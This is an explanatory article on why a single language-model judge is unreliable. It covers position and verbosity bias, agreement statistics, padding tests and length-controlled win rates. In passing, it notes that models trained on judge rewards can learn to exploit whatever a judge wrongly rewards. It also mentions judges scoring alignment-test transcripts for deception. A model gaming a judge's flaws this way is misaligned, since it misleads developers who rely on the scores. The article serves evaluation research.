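# Why a single language-model judge is unreliable: verbosity bias and the problem of weighing many criteria at once

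## How a language-model judge works and why one may not be enough

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades the output of another model or of a person. Developers began using such judges because open-ended tasks, such as drafting a letter or explaining a theorem, have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics compare an output with a reference text word by word, which works badly when many different answers would be good. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied language-model judges systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. GPT-4, the best judge they tried, agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another, and other developers quickly adopted the method.

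Single-judge evaluation is the cheapest arrangement. One model gives a verdict, usually in one call, and that verdict is the result. Whether this is good enough depends on what kinds of mistakes the judge makes and whether a second judge would make the same ones.

### From prompt to verdict

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judging process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to grade and C is the context around it, mostly instructions and criteria. The symbol ⊕ joins the two into one text. The model P then generates the evaluation E, which may be a choice, a score or a sentence.

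For example, a user might ask why the sky is blue and why it turns red at sunset. The answer "Air scatters blue light more than red light, so blue reaches us from every part of the sky" is correct but doesn't explain the red sunset.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees this answer next to a rival and picks the better one or calls a tie. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. They ask for a short explanation followed by a single-letter verdict. Suppose the rival explains the sunset correctly but claims that the daytime sky reflects the sea. A judge that puts accuracy first would choose our answer, but one that puts completeness first might choose the rival.

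In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time, for example 6 out of 10. This scales better than comparing answers in pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But separate scores can fail to show a small difference between two answers, and they may shift when the judge model changes.

Rubric grading breaks quality into criteria. In the formal version in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), each criterion is a statement about the answer that either holds or does not, and each carries a weight. The judge returns 1 or 0 for every statement. Rubrics can also include negative points for things an answer should avoid, as they do in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes. For the answer about the sky, a rubric might look like this:

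| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red | +3 | met | 3 |
| Explains that sunlight crosses more air at sunset | +2 | not met | 0 |
| Attributes the blue to reflection from the sea | −3 | not met | 0 |

Dividing the points earned by the positive points available gives 3/5, or 0.6. The pointwise judge gave a similar score, but the rubric also shows which criteria lowered it.

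A judge can apply a rubric in one joint call or in separate calls. In a joint call, it gives verdicts on all criteria at once. For example, Gu and colleagues reproduce a template for getting four ratings of a news summary from a single prompt. With separate calls, each request contains only one criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an evaluation of the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, used separate calls to have GPT-4.1 check 41,180 criteria for 3,474 answers. The median answer had 12 criteria, so it needed 12 calls instead of one.

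### What depends on the verdicts

Benchmarks rank models by win rates or average scores computed from these verdicts. Developers use the same numbers to choose between models or versions of one model. Some of these choices concern safety. Anthropic has used Petri, its open-source set of alignment tests, on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an "auditor" model simulates scenarios, and a judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Some of this testing already uses more than one judge. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), models from three companies each scored all 362 transcripts per tested model, but each judge scored a transcript only once, on more than a dozen dimensions.

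Verdicts also serve as training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Judging is cheap, costing roughly $12 for 50 training steps in one *Autorubric* (2026) run with about seven yes/no criteria per prompt. A judge's mistakes do more damage here than in a benchmark, because the trained model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model separately with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the final scores.

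### Random and systematic error

A simple model of a judge's score is

score = q + b + ε

where q is the true quality of the answer, b is an error that recurs on every call, and ε is an error that varies from call to call and averages zero. The mean of n independent calls has the same b, while the variance of the random part falls to 1/n of its original size. Repetition therefore removes random error and leaves systematic error where it was. It can even make matters worse, in a sense, since the average of fifty biased scores looks more trustworthy than one.

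Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much verdicts vary by asking two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of calls went against the judge's own majority verdict. About three in ten questions got the same verdict every time, but for a similar share, more than a fifth of calls went against the majority. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, to zero cut the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. At the normal temperature, a majority vote over 11 calls matched the 50-call verdict 95% of the time.

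These figures come from closely matched answers, where verdicts are least stable. The order of the two answers also varied between calls, so some of the flips may be due to order rather than chance. Eleven calls are enough to find the verdict the judge usually gives over 50 calls, but that verdict may still be wrong.

### Position bias and the order swap

Position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, is the easiest systematic error to catch, because the evaluator can run the comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders. The order doesn't change which answer is better, so a judge that picks the first answer both times has either made a mistake at least once or guessed between equally good answers. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two models answered a question about business etiquette in Japan, and GPT-4 called whichever answer came first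 more detailed. The researchers counted a win only when an answer won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. On deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.

Newer judges do better on the same benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. Swapping the order of the two answers changed roughly 9% of the median judge's verdicts on MT-Bench, and under 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. But many MT-Bench pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and those are easy to judge in either order.

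The order of two closely matched answers can still change a judge's verdict. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare news summaries of nearly equal length, with no option to call a tie. Swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the source article, so moving the article could shift their preference from the first summary to the second. Adding an "Equal" option and asking the judge to reflect on each criterion cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%.

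The order in which answers are shown can change the verdict even when the judge can tell them apart. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original machine-learning research design with a copy containing a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes picked the original when the two were shown in one order but not when they were swapped. In 92% of those cases, its explanation for the correct verdict identified the flaw.

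The direction of the bias varies too. Order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's summary comparisons in *BayesJudge* (2026). In 794 of them the model chose the second slot in both orders, and in one it chose the first slot in both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral on the same task. Yet Norman and colleagues found only a slight position bias in Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. A position-bias figure for a judge is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the task and the prompt.

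Repeating the same call reveals none of this. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, had the most reproducible verdicts of any judge that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. It also had the worst position bias of all 21 judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) states the general proposition that a judge's reliability and validity place no bound on each other.

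The order swap works because it changes only the order of the answers. There is no equally clean test for a judge's preference for its own style because, as Zheng and colleagues note, it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

The usual evidence for trusting a judge is how often it agrees with people. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

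κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For example, if two raters each choose "A", "B" and "tie" equally often, they will agree by chance a third of the time, so p_e is 1/3. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

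On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, which is only moderate. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, cannot explain all of it, because with chance agreement (p_e) at one third, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The rest seems to come from ties. The 85% leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, whereas the kappa appears to count them. A kappa of 0.48 implies an agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023 with ties counted; without ties, they reported 85%. If so, leaving out ties accounts for about 20 points of the 37-point gap and chance agreement for about 17, and both make the judge look better than it is.

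People do not score much higher, though. The human experts on MT-Bench agreed with one another on 63% of first-turn verdicts with ties counted, which is a kappa of about 0.45 by the same formula. A low kappa on this benchmark partly reflects how debatable the questions are, as well as the judge's errors.

JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels, separates judges far more sharply. Five of the 21 judges show the pattern:

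| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Verdicts changed by order swap, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 18.9% |

Llama 3.3 70B nearly matches the two judges above it in raw agreement on MT-Bench, but it drops from fifth place to twentieth on questions with a right answer. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or cut it to a minimum, and stronger models have appeared since, so the best current judges may well do better.

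### Two claims against the single judge

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluation is moving from single judges to systems in which several models plan, use tools and check one another. Two of the reasons it gives concern the single judge's verdicts.

The first is that a judge working in a single pass has "inherent parametric biases", such as favouring long answers or its own output patterns. "Parametric" means that the bias is in the model's trained weights. It is systematic error in the sense above, so more calls to the same model will not remove it. Such biases are well documented, but their size in current models is much less settled. Norman and colleagues, for instance, found almost no preference for length by their measure.

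The second claim is that judges suffer "cognitive overload" when they must assess every dimension of a complex rubric in one inference step, and so give coarse scores that miss specific faults. The survey provides much less support for this claim than for the first. It neither defines nor measures overload, and its only citation is to a multi-agent system for evaluating translations. The term comes from human psychology, where it describes a person who has more to keep in mind than their working memory can hold. A language model might grade long rubrics badly for different reasons. It writes its verdicts one after another, and each becomes part of the text that shapes the next, so an early verdict could influence later ones even if the model had enough capacity to assess every dimension.

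The survey uses both claims to argue for systems of several agents, but they also point to different remedies. A bias in the model's weights calls for another judge with different biases. If the problem is grading many criteria together, the same judge could grade them one at a time.

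## How much judges favour longer answers

Verbosity bias is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. Adding the red sunset to the answer that explains only why the sky is blue would make it longer and better, whereas repeating its point about blue light would only make it longer. A judge that prefers both longer versions is right about the first and biased about the second, but counting how often it picks the longer answer cannot separate the two cases.

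Researchers have measured judges' preference for longer answers in four main ways. The same judge can look strongly biased by one measure and neutral by another.

### Four measures and what each can miss

The most direct test uses padding. The experimenter takes an answer, makes a longer copy that adds no information, and asks the judge to choose between them. The padding score is

b = P(judge prefers the longer) − P(judge prefers the shorter)

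The score runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. Since the content is the same, a steady preference for the longer copy is a bias. But the result depends on the padding. If the padding includes a helpful example, the longer copy is better, and a good judge will look biased. If the padding is clumsy, a judge may reject it and still favour length in ordinary answers, where extra words usually carry some content.

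Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, use people's choices as the standard instead. They sort pairs by whether a person chose the longer or the shorter answer, and compare the judge's error rates in the two groups:

accuracy gap = P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer)

Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 48 of 100 pairs in which they chose the shorter answer, and on 15 of 100 in which they chose the longer. Its accuracy gap is 0.48 − 0.15 = 0.33. The gap is 0 for a judge whose mistakes are unrelated to length, and also for one that always agrees with people, even if those people favour long answers. The formula also ignores the size of the length difference, so a pair that differs by one word counts the same as a pair in which one answer is three times as long.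 Saito and colleagues therefore recommend plotting agreement against the length difference as well.

A third measure is the correlation between length and verdict:

r = corr(len(A) − len(B), v)

Here v is +1 if the judge picks answer A and −1 if it picks B. Anyone with a stored set of verdicts can compute this correlation without padded copies or human labels. But it doesn't account for quality, so even a perfect judge has a positive correlation on a benchmark where the better answers tend to be longer. If weak models write long, rambling answers, a perfect judge has a negative correlation, and a judge biased towards length could have a correlation of zero.

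The remaining measure compares the judge with people on the same pairs:

excess = (share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer) − (share in which people pick the longer)

This subtracts people's own preference for length, whether or not it is justified. It handles ties poorly because it counts each one as half a choice for each side. Suppose people call half the pairs a tie and choose the longer answer in 70% of the rest, which gives them a share of 60%. A judge that never calls a tie and picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs then has an excess of ten points, although it favours longer answers exactly as much as people do when they make a choice.

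### The judges of 2023

In an early test of padding, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained lists, lengthened the lists by repeating items, and checked whether the judge preferred the result. Saito and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. On this evidence, GPT-4, the best judge at the time, was nearly free of the bias.

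A list that repeats itself is easy to catch, however. Saito and colleagues looked at ordinary answers. They had Vicuna-7B, a small open model, answer three creative-writing prompts, including one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, 100 times each. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers in both orders. When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 almost always chose it.

Saito and colleagues acknowledge that the longer posts may have been better, so they turned to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between pairs of conversations with an assistant. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often with those who had chosen the shorter one. The gap in accuracy between the two cases was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. By this measure GPT-4 had about three quarters of its predecessor's bias, a far smaller improvement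 than in the test with repeated lists.

Even these gaps do not prove that GPT-4 valued length for its own sake, because the human raters in HH-RLHF also tended to prefer longer answers. A judge that could not tell which conversation was better would match the raters' choices most often by guessing the longer one, which alone would produce a positive gap. The distinction hardly matters to someone training a model on the verdicts, because the model learns to write longer answers either way.

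Whether judges favoured longer or shorter answers depended on the task. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment on news summaries in which GPT-4 rated shorter summaries higher for faithfulness and coverage. The effect was strong only when GPT-4 scored summaries one at a time.

### How newer judges respond to padding

In *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the training study of the same title by Liu and colleagues), Soumik (2026) tested whether five newer judges favour padded answers. The test has 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version, averaging 64 and 178 words respectively. The expanded versions elaborate without adding facts, so a judge should call each pair a tie.

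Three of the five judges favoured longer answers, with padding scores of +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers at −0.12. These scores come from a corrected analysis based on each answer's actual length rather than its place in the prompt. The paper still states in one sentence that all five judges preferred shorter answers, which conflicts with the corrected scores.

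With only 50 pairs, a judge that picked at random would score between about −0.28 and +0.28 in 95% of such tests. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly outside that range, but Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter answers rests on a net difference of six pairs. That preference also disappeared when Soumik's prompt asked for step-by-step analysis first, which moved Claude to +0.06 and GPT-4o to +0.26.

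In 16 of the 50 pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original, so the longer text was the original. The longer answer also came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, which would raise the padding score of a judge that favours the first position. This matters less, because even a judge that chose the first answer 20 percentage points more often than the second would gain only about 0.07 on that score.

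As a control, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary, so that the longer version really was more complete. All five judges chose the full version in 88% to 100% of pairs, whereas a judge that ignored both length and completeness would do so only about half the time. The control can't rule out verbosity bias, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100%. Such a judge would also have a padding score of +1, though, and none of the five came near that. Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models seem to favour longer answers without choosing on length alone.

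Padding also sways judges that grade answers about images. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) made padded versions of 200 such answers by adding redundant sentences. Five judges then chose between each original and its padded version, in both orders. They did worse on this test than on a test of position bias, and some strongly favoured the padded answers.

Lee and colleagues score judges more strictly than Soumik does. They count a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the concise original, while Soumik treats the two versions as equally good. A judge that chose at random would score 50% under Lee and colleagues' method and zero, the ideal score, under Soumik's. The sizes of the two sets of results therefore cannot be compared, although both studies found judges that clearly preferred padded answers.

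The main part of *MM-JudgeBias* suggests that surface features have a good deal of room to influence these judges. It has 1,804 samples and covers 26 models. Lee and colleagues take away or replace something that the judge needs, such as the image, and measure how far the score falls as a fraction of the furthest it could fall:

drop = (y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

Here y is the original score out of 10 and ŷ is the new one, and a score that rises counts as no drop. An answer that goes from 9 to 3 has a drop of 6/8, or 0.75. When the researchers blanked out both the question and the image, the score should have collapsed, because the judge had nothing to check the answer against. The average drop was only 0.55, with 0.99 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for GPT-5.1. A judge that still gives a high score under these conditions can base it only on the answer's text, including its length.

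### Do judges favour length more than people do?

Padded copies are artificial. In benchmarks, longer answers usually have more content too. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on such answers. Five models answered 243 instructions in seven languages, which gave 2,205 usable pairs. An annotator compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing the better answer or a tie on each. Twelve judges then graded the same pairs in both orders, with all five criteria in one call.

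On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of cases and people did in 60.2%, so people shared most of the judges' preference for length. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. The gap was largest for GPT-4o-mini (11.3 percentage points) and Llama 3.3 70B (9.9), and smaller for GPT-5 (3.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.8). Three small models often failed to return a readable verdict, and leaving them out raises the average gap from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

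The judges' excess depended strongly on how much the two answers differed in length, which the averages do not show. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than a quarter and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. A bias towards length would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for extra detail that the annotators did not share. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that their data cannot separate the effect of length from that of content.

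Ties also complicate the comparison, because the judges called far fewer of them than people did. Annotators called a tie on 72% of truthfulness verdicts and 95% of safety verdicts, so much of the excess on those criteria could come from this difference. The comparison is more reliable for overall quality, where annotators called a tie on only 14% of verdicts. The average excess there was 3.2 points, about half that for truthfulness or safety.

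The study's figure for ties avoids the problem. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. If the two answers really were equal, an unbiased judge that picked one anyway would pick the longer one about half the time. This is probably the best evidence in *PRIMEAPE* that judges use length to settle close calls. However, only one annotator labelled each pair before someone else reviewed the work, so some of the tie labels may have missed small differences in quality.

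The excess also varies with the annotators' own preferences. It was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but −2.8 in Hindi, where people chose the longer answer 77% of the time. GPT-5 chose longer answers 4.4 points less often than people did in English and 12.4 points more often in Spanish. With 86 Spanish pairs and a small team of annotators, this difference may come as much from the labels as from GPT-5. An average over several languages is safer than any one of these figures, but it would still be a mistake to treat 4.7 points as a fixed property of language-model judges.

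### Why one study finds almost no preference for length

Norman and colleagues got a very different result when they computed the correlation between length and verdict for their 21 judges on the 2,391 pairs in MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. They conclude that sensitivity to length has become much less of a practical concern over the past two generations of models, but caution that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring it.

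Several of the same models appear in the other studies:

| Judge | Padding score | Excess over people (points) | Length correlation, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +9.9 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +2.8 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | not tested | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | not tested | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +6.6 | 0.0035 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | +11.3 | 0.0103 |

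The padding score and the excess rank the judges differently. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted padding but chose longer ordinary answers more often than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did roughly the reverse. The two measures can differ because a judge may recognise filler and still overvalue detail. The correlations are harder to reconcile with the other two columns, because they are close to zero for every judge.

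Progress between generations cannot explain the gap, because all three studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, with the same weights. There is also little trend across generations in Norman and colleagues' own figures. The two highest values belong to older models, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B, but GPT-4o, from 2024, has 0.0031 and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, has 0.0032. Norman and colleagues also contrast their figures with those of older studies that measured a different quantity. Those studies reported that length and style accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts.

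Measuring the preference with a correlation does not explain the difference either. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about +0.25 for their four judges of news summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons in which the judge had a preference, and winners were on average 13 to 14 words longer than losers. When they made the models keep every summary close to a tenth of the article's length, the longer one still won about 57% of the time, and the correlation fell to +0.16. They had no human labels, so some of the preference may have been deserved. But two of their judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, are also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, and their correlations in that study were 0.0103 and 0.0024.

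The task could explain part of the difference. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), GPT-5 graded simulated customer-service agents on how fairly they handled complaints, and agents that wrote more did not score higher. Wordiness seemed to lower scores most on "interactional justice", which covers how the agent communicates with the customer. But this test counts all the words an agent wrote in a conversation, and a conversation may run long because it is going badly.

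In many MT-Bench pairs, one answer is much better than the other, so length should decide fewer comparisons there than among news summaries. That would reduce the effect of a length bias, but it would not by itself bring the correlation between length and the judge's preferences to zero. Even an unbiased judge's preferences would correlate with length if length and quality were correlated in the benchmark.

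How plausible a value near zero is therefore depends on the human labels. Suppose, for illustration, that people had chosen the longer answer in 65% of the pairs in which they had a preference. A judge with the usual 85% agreement, whose mistakes had nothing to do with length, would choose the longer answer in about 60%:

0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.35 ≈ 0.60

If all the length differences were the same size, that would mean a correlation of about 0.2. So if people on MT-Bench favour longer answers, a judge's correlation can be zero only if its mistakes favour shorter answers by just enough to cancel that preference, and this would have to be true of all 21 judges. If people have no such preference, a correlation of zero is unsurprising. Norman and colleagues do not report the correlation for the human labels, which would show which is the case.

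There is another possible explanation, in the arithmetic of the order swap. Imagine a pair with one answer of 300 words and one of 100, and a judge that picks the long answer in both orders. Code its verdict as +1 when it chooses the first answer shown and −1 when it chooses the second:

| Order shown | Verdict | Length difference, recomputed | Length difference, carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, then short | +1 | +200 | +200 |
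| Short, then long | −1 | −200 | +200 |

If the program recomputes the length difference after the swap, both rows show that the longer answer won. If it keeps the original difference, the second row cancels the first, so every pair that the judge decides consistently adds nothing to the correlation, however strongly the judge favours length. The same happens if the program translates the verdicts back to the original answers but still reverses the sign of the length difference.

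Norman and colleagues do not state how they coded the verdicts or whether they recomputed the difference, so there is no proof that this happened, but their correlations are small enough to make it worth checking. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 from its true value, yet all 21 of theirs lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The judges graded the same pairs and mostly agreed, so one lucky sample could have brought them all close to zero. But if consistent pairs cancelled, only the roughly 9% of verdicts that change with the order would contribute, and chance would typically produce values of about 0.006, close to those reported.

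Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict and their code, which would let others recompute the correlation and compare it with the one for the human labels. Until someone does, their result is weak evidence that judges have stopped favouring length. Evidence about the newest judges is therefore limited, because among these studies only theirs measures verbosity bias in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newest judges in *PRIMEAPE* date from 2025.

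## Where the preference for length comes from and how scores are corrected for it

A judge might favour longer answers because they contain more information, because it learned the preference from people, or because length is easier to detect than correctness. The cause matters because correcting a score for length makes sense if the extra words are filler, but not if they contain what the user needed.

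### Longer answers usually contain more information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge perceives in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who knows the question. Repeating a paragraph makes an answer longer but adds almost no entropy.

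To test the split, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 everyday requests in the AlpacaEval benchmark under different prompts. GPT-4 also judged each answer against GPT-4's normal answer to the same request, so an unchanged answer would win 50% of the time. One experiment kept information mass roughly constant. Answers pasted three times in a row won less than half their comparisons, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Another experiment asked only for brevity or for detail. The concise answers won 16% of the time and the detailed ones 66%.

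GPT-4 was therefore responding to more than the word count. But the formula assumes that the two parts can be added together, and the experiments show only that both matter. A request for detail may also change how accurate or well organised an answer is. Entropy also doesn't measure usefulness, since a digression on the history of optics would add information to the answer about the blue sky without helping anyone who asked about sunsets.

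### People favour longer answers too

When people compared the same GPT-4 answers, they preferred the concise version to the normal one 11% of the time and the detailed version to the normal one 62% of the time. That gap is 51 percentage points, compared with 50 for GPT-4 as the judge, so GPT-4 was no more sensitive to length than people were on this test.

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found much the same in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers and GPT-4 each judged 21,690 pairs of answers. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often, as they did in the Hindi part of *PRIMEAPE*. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, possibly because very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish.

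Judges could have learned their preference for length in training. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between them. *Penalizing Length* (2025) cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based on length alone reproduced much of the improvement from such training. Hu and colleagues scored their GPT-4 answers with ten reward models, and the average score rose from 1.2 for concise answers to 3.2 for normal ones and 4.1 for detailed ones.

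Those rising scores could partly reflect better answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity by using school mathematics problems, where a correct answer stays correct however long it is. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded correct one (about 480 words). A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. A model from 2023 preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes chose the short wrong answer instead. This suggests that training data can determine even the direction of the bias, although the 2023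 model also had a different architecture.

Fein and colleagues could also remove much of the preference from inside the model. They averaged the model's internal activations for padded and for short correct answers, and took the difference as a "length direction" p. They then subtracted the part of each activation h that lay along it:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

In the older model, the correction cut the correlation between reward and length on a general benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models tested fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In these models, then, the preference for length is largely separable from the ability to recognise a good answer. The same may not hold for a chat model prompted to act as a judge, because it writes a verdict instead of computing a single score.

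### Length as a substitute for checking

A judge that cannot tell which answer is correct must choose on some other basis. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested this with judges that grade answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, so a judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would be right 68% of the time. The judges tested were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was worse in half the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance, as it would for a judge following that rule. More informative answers are usually longer, so a judge that prefers them would also appear to favour length.

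*PARIKSHA* reports similar evidence of weak checking. When human annotators had found made-up claims in both answers, GPT-4 chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. GPT-4 may have missed the errors, but the figure doesn't show what it based its choices on.

If judges rely on length because they cannot check an answer, giving them the correct answer should reduce that reliance. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and grade one another's work. When the graders had the official rubric, Lin found no preference for length. Longer answers to the same question did score higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but the relationship disappeared when Lin compared writers. Lin concludes that the longer answers scored higher because they were more complete.

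Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by about 7 points out of 100 and lowered agreement between judges from 0.89 to 0.63, where 1 means they are interchangeable. The judges evidently needed something to check against, but this doesn't prove that they relied on length without it.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) looked for the preference inside a small vision-language model as it answered 200 questions about pictures of birds, each with a short correct option and a longer wrong one. Early layers showed almost no preference for the longer option. A preference emerged at layer 14, and the model typically settled on its answer by layer 24. The bias therefore arises while the model is processing the question, before it writes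 anything. The model was answering questions rather than judging answers, so the same may not hold for a judge.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added superficial cues to answers, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Each type of cue shifted the judge's activations in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift to the activations for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue largely restored the original score. They ran these tests only with cues that lower scores. Filler phrases raised the scores given by their main test judge, Llama 3.1 8B, by only about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so there was little preference for length to explain. The evidence that judges use length or detail as a substitute for checking comes mainly from their verdicts, not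 from inside the models.

### The length-controlled win rate

The best-known length correction is for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests. A GPT-4 judge compares each of the tested model's answers with one from a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this rate was easy to manipulate. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

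Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses a logistic regression, which converts a sum of terms into a probability:

P(model wins) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + ψγ)

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The first term, θ, is the model's strength relative to the baseline. In the length term, Δ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects this model's results. In the last term, which adjusts for the request, γ is the request's difficulty for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

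The tanh function levels off at −1 and +1, so another hundred words matter less when one answer is already much longer than the other. It also changes sign when the two models swap places, so a model's win rate against itself stays at 50% and the two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for each request from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero for every request, recalculate the probabilities and average them.

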